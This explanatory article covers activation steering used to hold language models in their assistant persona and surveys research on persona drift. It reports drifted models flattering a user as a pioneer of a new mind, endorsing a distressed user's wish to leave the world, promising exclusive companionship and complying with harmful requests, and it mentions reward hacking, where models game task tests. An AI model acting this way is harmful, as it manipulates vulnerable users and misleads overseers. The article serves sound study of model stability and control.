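# Fixed, capped and conditional activation steering for keeping a language model in its assistant persona

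## What activation steering is and why it is used to hold a persona

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. It leaves the trained parameters unchanged, so the effect disappears when the operator turns it off. Researchers have used it to make models more or less sycophantic and to make them refuse certain requests. More recently, they have used it to keep chat models in their default persona, a helpful assistant. Models drift from that persona in some long conversations, and steering can bring them back to it. Operators can apply steering constantly or only after the model has drifted, and the choice affects both how well the model keeps the persona and what else changes in its replies.

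### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, that list then passes through a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a token's numbers change along the way. At first they represent the token's meaning without context, so "bank" could be a lender or the side of a river. Attention layers then add information from earlier tokens (if "mud" and "fish" came before, it is a riverbank), and other layers between them process the result further. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a score for every possible next token, picks one of the likely ones, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

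An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running version of this list the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so at any point the stream is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers have added so far. In large models it can be tens of thousands of numbers long.

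This design makes steering easy. Because the layers work by adding to the residual stream, an engineer can add a vector too, and the layers above will process it along with everything else. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Attention also carries it to later tokens, so a vector added at one middle layer can affect a whole reply.

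The choice of what to add to an activation draws on the linear representation hypothesis. An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. According to the hypothesis, models encode many concepts as directions in that space. The projection of an activation onto a direction is a single number that measures how far the activation extends that way. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Text or pictures of the bridge produce large values along it. Researchers at Anthropic clamped the value at ten times its normal maximum, meaning they held it there whatever it would otherwise have been. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

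There is considerable evidence for the hypothesis for concepts like bridges. It is less certain that a single direction can represent something as diffuse as a character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) assume that it can in their method for stabilizing the assistant, but they think this assumption is probably flawed because a model may store part of the persona nonlinearly or in its weights.

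### Finding a direction by subtraction

To find the direction for a trait, researchers usually run the model on prompts that bring the trait out and on prompts that bring out the opposite, then average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, and whatever the two groups have in common tends to cancel out of it.

An imaginary model has activations of only two numbers. When it answers three questions as the assistant, its activations are (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 2). When it answers the same questions as a pirate, they are (1, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 7), which average to (2, 6). Subtracting the pirate average from the assistant average gives (3, −4). This vector has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, −0.8), which has the same direction and length 1. Projecting an activation onto this new vector means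 multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 for the assistant average and 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −3.6 for the pirate average.

Suppose that late in a conversation the model produces (3, 4). Its projection is −1.4, well below the assistant's usual 1.4. Adding two units of the direction moves the activation to (4.2, 2.4) and raises the projection by exactly 2, to 0.6. But if the first number alone also represents how formal the text is, raising it from 3 to 4.2 has the unintended effect of increasing formality. Real models have this problem on a large scale because they store more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, which forces the directions to overlap. Beckmann and Queloz describe the resulting interference, in which activating one feature partly activates another.

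Steering methods differ mainly in how they build the contrast. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same question but ended in different answer letters, one matching the desired behavior and the other its opposite. The researchers took the difference in activations at the answer letter and averaged it over hundreds of pairs, which reduced the noise found in an earlier method that used a single pair. They then multiplied the resulting vector by a chosen number and added it to the activations at every token after the user's prompt.

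For character traits, the contrast usually comes from whole responses. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) paired each of 20 prompts with five phrasings of an instruction to show a trait such as evil, and also had the model answer under opposite instructions. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only answers that passed on both. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then subtracted the average for the opposite answers from the average for the trait answers. Lu and colleagues likewise subtracted the average activations over many played characters from the default assistant activations, and named the result the Assistant Axis.

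Whole responses differ in more ways than answer letters, which differ in almost nothing except the behavior at issue. A pirate's answer and an assistant's answer also differ in vocabulary, sentence length and probably subject, and some of these differences may remain in the vector after averaging.

### The assistant persona

A chat model learns its assistant character late in training. In pre-training, developers first train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and predicting well requires some model of the people in the text. For example, suppose that in a story Linda asks David for a reference for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story, the network has to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pre-trained network to an author with a large cast of characters.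 This network can already serve as a crude assistant if someone formats its input as a dialogue and puts a few sample conversations first.

Post-training makes the assistant reliable. Developers feed the model dialogues with users and adjust its parameters to make the assistant's turns more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. At the leading laboratories this now includes what *Open Character Training* (2025) describes as character training, which aims at traits like curiosity and open-mindedness as well as good answers. The assistant persona is the character this training produces. Marks and colleagues think post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model can already play and leaves the others in place. They are unsure how complete this account is, and they warn that interpretability tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence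 in favor of their view.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas from successive snapshots of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published its training checkpoints. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and these early vectors still steered the chat model after all of its post-training. Post-training had therefore weakened some unwanted personas without removing the directions that produce them.

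The assistant also overlaps with the personas it is assigned. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, broke the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, into features as it answered emotional messages in its default voice, as assigned personas (including a janitor and a dog) and as the narrator of stories. The assigned personas kept a core of the assistant's features and added others, while characters in stories lacked the core. The researchers also found features for an immersive, theatrical mode that normally accompanies role-play and storytelling but sometimes switched on in the default setting when a user expressed strong emotion. Gemma entered this mode at once, whereas Llama 3.1 8B entered it gradually over several turns. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

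This kind of slide can happen without ill intent. A model predicts each reply from the whole text so far, and the original description of its role makes up a shrinking share of that text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the conversation extends or overwrites this description, which changes the role. Movement away from the assistant persona during a conversation is called persona drift. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's region of activation space.

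A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the top of the conversation, can also remind a model of its persona, but Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which personas set this way faded within a few turns as the model's attention to the prompt decayed. A steering vector is not part of the text, so it does not get further away as the conversation grows. An operator can also set its strength and combine it with a prompt. In tests on Llama 2 13B, Panickssery and colleagues found that for most behaviors, this combination changed the model's behavior more than the prompt alone.

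### Three forms and two standards

Additive steering, the fixed form, adds the same vector at the same strength to every activation it treats. Activation capping changes an activation's projection onto a direction only when the projection passes a threshold, and moves it back just to that threshold. Conditional steering applies a vector only when a separate condition, the trigger, is met.

Capped and conditional steering overlap a little. Lu and colleagues call capping "a form of conditional steering", which is fair, since it leaves many activations unchanged. Capping tests the same projection it corrects, and the size of the shortfall sets the size of the correction. In other conditional methods, the trigger can test something else, and when it fires, the method usually adds the full vector. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), for example, the method checks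 the prompt once and, if the result is positive, steers every token that follows. Most steering methods have no test. The review of earlier work in *GAPS* (2026) describes them as acting at every generation step and on every dimension of the activation.

A method for holding a persona has to meet two standards. It should keep the model in its assistant character over many turns, so the twentieth reply is more informative than the first. It should also change the model's behavior as little as possible when the persona needs no correction, such as when a user asks it to fix a spreadsheet formula. The baseline for this second standard is the same model without steering, including its mistakes.

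Tests of steering need to measure both whether it prevents persona drift and whether it preserves ordinary behavior, because it is easy to do perfectly on one and fail the other. A vector of strength zero leaves ordinary behavior unchanged but does nothing about drift. A very strong one might keep the model sounding like an assistant for a hundred turns while making its answers much worse. Panickssery and colleagues found that the quality of open-ended text declined at larger multipliers, so they restricted their range. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits, but coherence dropped to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

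*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement of the trade-off. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison, and measured both the intended effect and the damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities. Both generally increased with steering strength. No activation method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. Methods that learn their intervention through training tended to do better than methods that don't, such as subtracting averages, the standard way to get a persona vector. However, the task was to insert one of 500 assorted concepts into answers to instructions. Keeping a model near its default may well take a gentler push than making it mention something unrelated, so the result is more a warning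 about side effects in persona work than an estimate of their size.

Steering one behavior can change others, partly because their directions overlap. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) maps these overlaps by steering one behavior at a time and recording how every other behavior shifts. A fixed vector acts on every conversation, whether or not the persona is slipping, so its side effects also reach ordinary requests such as a spreadsheet question. Capping and conditional steering are meant to avoid this by acting less often, but they help only if the threshold or trigger is set correctly. A trigger that misses gradual drift, for example, leaves ordinary behavior intact but fails to hold the persona.

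A threshold can also trigger when it shouldn't, during ordinary use. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured where the default assistant of Qwen3-32B sits in 31 languages, relative to a cap that Lu and colleagues had calibrated in English. Only the English default lay above the threshold. In the other 30 languages, including Swahili, the cap would raise the model's normal activations, even though it appeared to do little harm in English tests. The shift would be largest in the languages with the least training text. These are average positions, and they don't show how much the replies would suffer.

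Requested role-play is a harder problem because the two standards can conflict even with perfect calibration. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona. A novelist who asks for a bitter, rambling narrator wants the model to leave its default manner for a few pages. Doing this well produces a low projection, which a method that measures only the projection cannot distinguish from drift.

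## Observations of persona drift in conversations

In early studies of drift, researchers asked a model test questions at several points in a conversation and scored its answers. More recent studies measure how far the model's activations during its replies are from those it produces in its assistant persona. Neither method measures harm, which has to be tested separately.

### How fast a system prompt wears off

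Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. One copy played the user and the other the agent, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." The researchers probed the agent only after the conversation ended, so the probes could not influence it. They went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question and had the agent answer that instead. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

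The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, covering such things as the agent's character, its language and facts it had to remember, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts. Llama 2 70B became significantly worse at following its own system prompt within the eight rounds. It also began to follow the user's system prompt, which it had never seen. For example, an agent talking to a user told to be joyful would tend to become joyful too. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by about 10%. Both models are now very old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

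The scoring programs only work for instructions that a program can check. *SPASM* (2026) instead questions a simulated persona about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measures how far the later embeddings are from the first. This method also works for vaguer personas, but it counts a character as drifting even when its worries change for a good reason.

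Li and colleagues suspected that attention caused the drift. When a transformer produces a token, each of its attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. The researchers tracked the share that went to the system prompt in one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost flat while the agent was writing and fell sharply from one turn to the next, after new text from the user arrived. Simple dilution by a growing text would have shrunk the share with every new token.

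Li and colleagues explain the plateaus and drops in attention to the system prompt with a simplified transformer that has only attention layers. In it, the tokens of the system prompt occupy a narrow cone of directions, and whatever the agent writes stays in or near that cone. The user's words can point in any direction, so they widen the cone, and the prompt's share of it shrinks. This explanation fits the plateaus and drops, but it doesn't show that falling attention makes the agent disobey. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only a correlation between the two.

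Split-softmax, a remedy for persona drift, raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and scales down the rest so that the total is still 1. With a power of 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. It was compared with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages and with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on the next-token scores. All three methods lowered the model's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as their strength increased. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax generally kept the model following its system prompt at least as well as the other two did. Guidance worked very well in the first round but less well after that. Split-softmax was better in the early rounds and repetition was better in the later ones, so a test of only a few turns would have been misleading about which method to use in a long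 conversation.

### Building the Assistant Axis

A chat model has a default assistant persona even without a system prompt, so there may be no written instruction to check its answers against. Lu and colleagues looked for the persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers first drew up 275 roles, ranging from editors and gamers to oracles and hive minds. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, since a diplomat and a cynic would answer it differently. The researchers also collected 1,200 default answers to the same questions, with either no system prompt or a bland one like "Respond as yourself."

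A second language model then sorted the role answers into three groups: those in which the tested model fully took on the role, those in which it adopted some of the role's manner but still called itself an AI, and those in which it refused or ignored the role. The researchers discarded the third group and treated the other two separately, so a role such as "robot" could yield two vectors. Where at least ten answers remained, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all response tokens. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

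Next they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread, and so on. In all three models, the first component had characters like bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' loadings on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The later components were harder to interpret and differed more between models.

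The analysis did not include the default assistant. When projected onto the first component, the assistant's average activation was only 3% of the way in from one end of the range. On the other nine of the top ten components, it was at least 27% from either end. This is good evidence that the models themselves organize characters partly by how much they resemble the assistant. The choice of roles must also have some influence, because a list with fewer ghosts and consultants would spread out differently.

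Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis with the subtraction described earlier, at every layer and only with the fully role-played vectors. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. They recommend the subtraction because it puts the assistant at one end by construction. The first component does not guarantee this, and in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their models, the default assistant was not at either end of it.

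A model's position on this axis only partly describes its state. When the models answered ordinary chat messages, all the persona components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and most of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies. The far end of the axis is an average over hundreds of characters, so a low projection indicates that the model is unlike its usual persona but not which character it has adopted.

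### Which conversations move a model

After finding the axis, Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems people might take to a therapist, and the philosophy of AI. They wrote five user characters for each subject and generated 20 topics for each character, which gave 100 conversations per subject. One user was a physics student with a simulation that wouldn't work, and another was a perfectionist graduate student who wrote late at night when her therapist wasn't available. Three other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) took turns playing the users. The models under test had no system prompt, so fading attention to a system prompt cannot explain any drift.

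Coding conversations stayed near the assistant end throughout, and writing conversations mostly did. In therapy and philosophy conversations, the projection fell much lower for all three models and all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Llama was most stable in writing and drifted most in philosophy.

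These results show that a model can drift without any attempt to break it, but they aren't a good guide to how often this happens. The simulated users were told that their purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. They were also told to avoid politeness and keep to about two sentences, which is not how most people confide in someone. People inspected all the transcripts for naturalness, and three different simulated users produced similar results, so the drift wasn't due to a quirk of any one of them. But all three had the same instructions, and Lu and colleagues call for a replication with human users.

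To find out what moved the models, Lu and colleagues embedded about 15,000 user messages for each model and used the embeddings to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The embeddings explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the message it has just received, and much less on where it was before.

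That makes "drift" a slightly misleading word. It suggests that a model moves further from the assistant persona with every turn, whereas these models behaved more as if they were matching the tone of the latest message. They moved away from the persona in large part because the users' messages changed, and those messages were themselves responses to what the model had said. This interpretation calls for some caution because the messages came from all four subjects, so some of their predictive power probably comes from differences between subjects, such as between a coding question and a confession. The regression also left out the model's previous position, so it can't rule out that this position had some effect of its own.

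High projections followed requests for checklists, technical explanations, practical instructions and edits to a draft. Low projections followed messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or describe its experience. One user complained that it was "still hedging", and another asked what the air tasted like when the tokens ran out. Low projections also followed emotional disclosures and the requests for an author's voice mentioned earlier. In one disclosure, a user described a pottery class where their hands wouldn't stop shaking. The message contained no manipulation and was the kind of thing people do tell chatbots.

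A conversation can also move the model back toward the assistant persona without any steering. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker who dealt in inside information, and its projection dropped at once. Questions about the broker's past pushed it lower. The projection rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and after enough of these it returned to the assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time.

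### Two copies of a model with nothing to do

In May 2025, Anthropic described a stranger kind of drift in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model). Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom." In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times in an average transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

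Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that 90% of conversations went through the whole progression, but Anthropic's account gives that figure only for the opening discussions of consciousness.

Claude sometimes drifted even when it had a task. In automated safety tests, where another model gave Claude a specific job or role, about 13% of the conversations reached the same spiritual state within 50 turns. One of them had begun with plans for a criminal network on the dark web. The length of the conversation also mattered. When Anthropic let the copies of Claude end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had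 not reached the spiritual stage.

These conversations between copies of a model may involve drift away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, since Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model far in that direction often makes it sound mystical and theatrical. This connection is a guess, because Anthropic's account relies only on the text of the conversations, without projections onto the axis. Ko and Geiping cite one proposed explanation, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies and the effect compounds. A human user would normally interrupt this loop by asking for something.

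Anthropic repeated the experiment across several generations of Claude for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. The newer models still didn't sustain a normal conversation. In 57% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.6, the models ended by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of those between copies of Mythos Preview, they ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why they couldn't finish. The bliss ending disappeared as training changed, possibly because of those changes, but the tendency to fall into loops remained. Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have no section on such conversations.

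Ko and Geiping report that other developers' models have their own end states. They staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and some between different models. They embedded every reply and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which left mostly differences of style and stance. Copies of each model started in roughly the same place as the other models, then moved toward a region characteristic of their own model.

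The score Ko and Geiping use to show that these regions are separate is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbor by the spread of the model's own final replies. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centers, so the score can't fall below 1, and two groups with the same center and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeat runs are more convincing because selected models returned to similar regions with three different random seeds, and the pattern held when the debaters had neutral roles.

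When different models debated, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This is consistent with Anthropic's April card, in which half of Haiku's exchanges with a copy of itself were mainly about the conversation. These results, and the agents that absorbed their users' prompts in the study by Li and colleagues, suggest that how a model's persona drifts depends a good deal on its conversation partner.

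### From position on the axis to harm

In one conversation published by Lu and colleagues, Qwen hedged at first when a user asked about its consciousness. As the user pressed on, Qwen's projection fell, and it ended by calling the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind and dismissing the family's worries about the user. In another, Llama 3.3 70B was cautious at first with a user in distress, later claimed a special bond, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In both conversations, the replies got worse as the projection fell. But the researchers designed these conversations to look for problems, so the examples show only that drift and harm can occur together.

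The team combined each of the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, and recorded the projection of each reply. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful requests, one at a time, and counted how often the model complied. Harmful replies were more common when the projection was further from the assistant. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 in size, so the projection accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies (the square of the correlation).

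Most of the variation came from something else, probably the role the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful replies were very rare at the assistant end of the axis, so a high projection was a fairly reliable sign of safety in this test. They were more likely at low projections, but a low projection did not reliably predict them.

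The experiment tested assigned roles, which limits what it shows about drift. The model had instructions to be a demon, which could have lowered the projection and independently encouraged the harmful answer. Natural drift involves no such instructions. Nobody in the study made a harmful request at the end of several hundred naturally drifted conversations and compared the results with those from undrifted ones.

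The multi-turn safety tests in Anthropic's April 2026 card are closer to natural use, though they don't measure the persona. On single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harmless reply more than 99% of the time. In longer conversations on the same subject, it responded appropriately throughout in only 64%, compared with 94% for Mythos Preview. One poor reply fails a whole conversation, so drift can't explain the whole gap between single messages and longer conversations. The results still show that good behavior on the first message is weak evidence about the rest of the conversation, and that models released within months of each other can differ a lot.

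Much of the movement along the axis is harmless or wanted, as when a novelist asks for a bitter narrator. The fall in projection during therapy conversations is ambiguous. Part of it may reflect a warmer, less businesslike manner, which is probably right for someone whose hands are shaking. But it may also partly be the start of the exclusive companionship that Qwen offered another lonely user when it promised to be with them forever.

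## What each form does to an activation

All the methods compared here move an activation along one line, toward the assistant persona or away from it. They differ in how far they move it and in which measurement sets that distance. Each method can be written as a short formula, and many of its strengths and weaknesses follow from the formula alone.

### The operations

Let h be the activation for one token at one layer, and let v be a vector of length 1 that points toward the assistant. Let p = ⟨h, v⟩ be the projection of h onto v. Because v has length 1, adding dv to h raises p by exactly d.

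| Form | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Additive steering | h + αv | p + α |
| Clamping to c | h + (c − p)v | c |
| Capping at τ | h + max(0, τ − p)v | p or τ, whichever is larger |
| Conditional steering | h + gαv | p + α if g = 1, p if g = 0 |

The operator chooses the strength α, the clamped value c and the threshold τ in advance. In conditional steering, g is 1 when the trigger is met and 0 otherwise.

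Each form has variations. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, multiply the strength of an added vector by the length of each token's activation. The push then varies from token to token, but additive steering is still a fixed method because the push doesn't depend on whether the model has drifted. Clamping to zero, called directional ablation, removes the direction from the activation.

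Another method, COAST, fixes the angle between the activation and the direction without changing the activation's length. Operators can apply COAST or simple addition either to the opening tokens of a reply or throughout it (*One Token Can Be Enough*, 2026).

The length of v matters for capping. In the imaginary model described earlier, the raw difference between the assistant and pirate averages was (3, −4), which has length 5. If an engineer used that vector in the capping formula without dividing it by 5, a shortfall of 1 would raise the measured value by 25 instead of 1, because the length enters once when the formula measures the activation along v and again when it adds v. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) avoids this by dividing by the squared length of its direction.

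### A cap that works as a floor

Lu and colleagues write capping in a different but equivalent form, h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0). With a threshold τ of 8 and a projection ⟨h, v⟩ of 5, the minimum is −3, and subtracting −3v adds 3v to the activation. With a projection of 9, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change.

The name "capping" is confusing because a cap is normally an upper limit, and this one is a lower limit on p, the activation's projection onto the assistant direction v. It is also an upper limit on the projection onto the opposite direction, −v. That projection is −p, so keeping p at or above 8 is the same as keeping −p at or below −8.

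*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model games the tests for a task instead of solving it. The paper calls an upper limit on a hacking direction a cap, and a lower limit on a desirable direction a floor. In its terms, the method that holds a model on the Assistant Axis is a floor.

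Meek and colleagues also report that caps tended to work better than floors. The choice of vector probably explains the difference, because they used floors only with a vector for references to written rules against hacking, and caps only with other vectors. Reversing the sign of a vector turns a cap into a floor and vice versa, so the comparison is little evidence about the operations themselves.

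### The smallest correction

Capping makes the smallest change that brings a low projection up to the threshold. Any movement perpendicular to v would make the change larger without raising the projection. Cheng and Amo Alonso proved this for a more general method, which keeps a model's score for an attribute such as toxicity between two limits. When the score is already within the limits, the method leaves the activation unchanged. When the upper and lower limits are equal, the method becomes clamping.

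*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) derives the version with only a lower limit, for models that process both images and text. The correction is proportional to how far the activation falls below that limit.

"Smallest" here refers to ordinary length, which weights every direction equally. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so Meek and colleagues measure a change against the spread of the model's unsteered activations. A push then counts as large if it produces a combination of numbers the model rarely produces by itself. By this measure, the best correction usually isn't straight along v. For example, if a model's replies normally become more formal as they become more assistant-like, the least unusual correction would also raise formality a little.

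All the forms in the table also move the activation along other directions that overlap with v. A push of d units along v changes the projection onto another direction of length 1 by d times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This overlap can be large. Xenos and colleagues built steering vectors from examples of which about 90% came from one cluster of topics, and a vector made by subtracting averages had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction for that topic. Pushing an activation 4 units along such a vector would move it about 3.4 units toward the topic.

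An impure direction causes a second problem for capping. Capping uses the same direction to measure drift and to correct it, so a change of subject alone could lower the projection and trigger a correction. This could happen with the Assistant Axis, because its projections differ between conversations about code and conversations about feelings.

### Four turns of a conversation

Suppose a model's replies in four successive turns have projections of 12, 9, 5 and 2. An operator could add 4 to each projection, clamp them to 10, cap them at 8, or add 4 only when the mean of the latest two turns is below 6.

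| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Add 4 | 16 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Clamp to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Cap at 8 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Add 4 if the two-turn mean is below 6 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The total adds the sizes of the changes, so the clamp's reduction of the first turn from 12 to 10 counts as 2. For the conditional method, the means are 12 (from the first turn alone), 10.5, 7 and 3.5, so only the fourth turn triggers steering. The example ignores any effect of one turn on the next.

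Adding 4 changes the first two turns, which needed no correction, and still leaves the fourth at 6. To keep every turn at 8 or above, the operator would have to add 6 each time, giving projections of 18, 15, 11 and 8. The total change would be 24, compared with 9 for the cap. Cheng and Amo Alonso likewise criticize fixed pushes in general for often steering some activations too much and others too little.

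Clamping lowers the projection of activations that are more assistant-like than the target, and it removes every difference between the turns along this direction. If later layers use the projection to set the tone of a reply, for instance, they lose that information. Addition preserves the differences exactly because it shifts every projection by the same amount. Capping preserves them above the threshold and removes them below it.

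The cap made a smaller total change than addition in this conversation, but it also made the largest single change, 6 units on the last turn. If all four projections had been 2, the cap would have changed every turn by 6 and addition by 4. Capping changes activations less than addition when drift is rare or slight, but it can change them more when a model spends most of a conversation far from the assistant persona.

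Meek and colleagues give three reasons to prefer capping in principle: its changes are small, they affect only some tokens, and they keep activations in a narrower and more predictable range. The first two depend on where the operator sets the threshold. These advantages don't guarantee better performance, since a vector trained specifically for addition gave the best results in their tests on reward hacking.

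The table also represents each turn by a single number, but steering acts on individual tokens, so a cap can change a reply whose average is already above the threshold. For example, a reply of four tokens with projections of 4, 8, 12 and 12 has an average of 9, which is above the threshold of 8. The cap still raises the first token from 4 to 8, which raises the average to 10.

The same thing can happen to whole replies. Lu and colleagues chose a threshold close to the default assistant's average projection. If ordinary replies are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the threshold, and the cap raises their projections slightly. The claim that capping leaves normal activations unchanged is therefore only partly true at this setting.

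### Capping as a kind of conditional steering

Capping fits the formula for conditional steering if the strength can vary. It applies when the projection p is below the threshold τ, and its strength is τ − p, which falls to zero as p approaches τ. With τ = 8, a projection of 7.9 rises by 0.1, and one of 8.1 does not change.

A fixed vector with the same trigger instead adds its full strength whenever the projection is below the threshold. With a threshold of 8 and a strength of 4, it raises a projection of 7.9 to 11.9 but leaves one of 8.1 unchanged. Two nearly equal projections end up far apart, and the one that started further from the assistant ends up closer to it. A similar reversal occurs in the four-turn example, where the conditional method leaves the third turn at 5 and raises the fourth from 2 to 6.

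*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tests two methods that lie between capping and a triggered vector. Both change a token's activation only if its projection is below a boundary. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the projection to a fixed target, normally some distance above the boundary. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects the projection across the boundary, so one that is 3 below ends up 3 above.

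With a boundary of 8 and a target of 10, the first method would turn the example's projections into 12, 9, 10 and 10. The mirror method would give 12, 9, 11 and 14, so the turn that had drifted furthest would end up the most assistant-like. At half strength, the mirror method moves each low projection to the boundary, which makes it identical to capping.

Other conditional methods use one direction for the trigger and another for the correction. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* compares the activation with a condition vector, which represents a kind of prompt, and adds a separate behavior vector if the similarity is above or below a threshold, whichever the operator chooses. Several conditions can share one behavior vector, which is added if any of them is met.

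The similarity in that method is the cosine between the activation and its projection onto the condition vector, so an activation and its exact opposite get the same score. Real activations rarely reverse completely, but anyone adapting the method to the Assistant Axis would need a measure that keeps the sign, because the two ends of the axis require opposite responses.

### Missed and false triggers

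A trigger can miss drift or fire when there is none. Capping misses any persona change that leaves the assistant projection unchanged, and it would correct the angel and the demon mentioned earlier by about the same amount.

A separate trigger can use evidence other than the projection. For example, it could check whether the user has asked for fiction, and leave the activation unchanged while the model writes a bitter narrator for a novelist. It could also check the user's message or the reply for signs of harm that the projection doesn't reflect.

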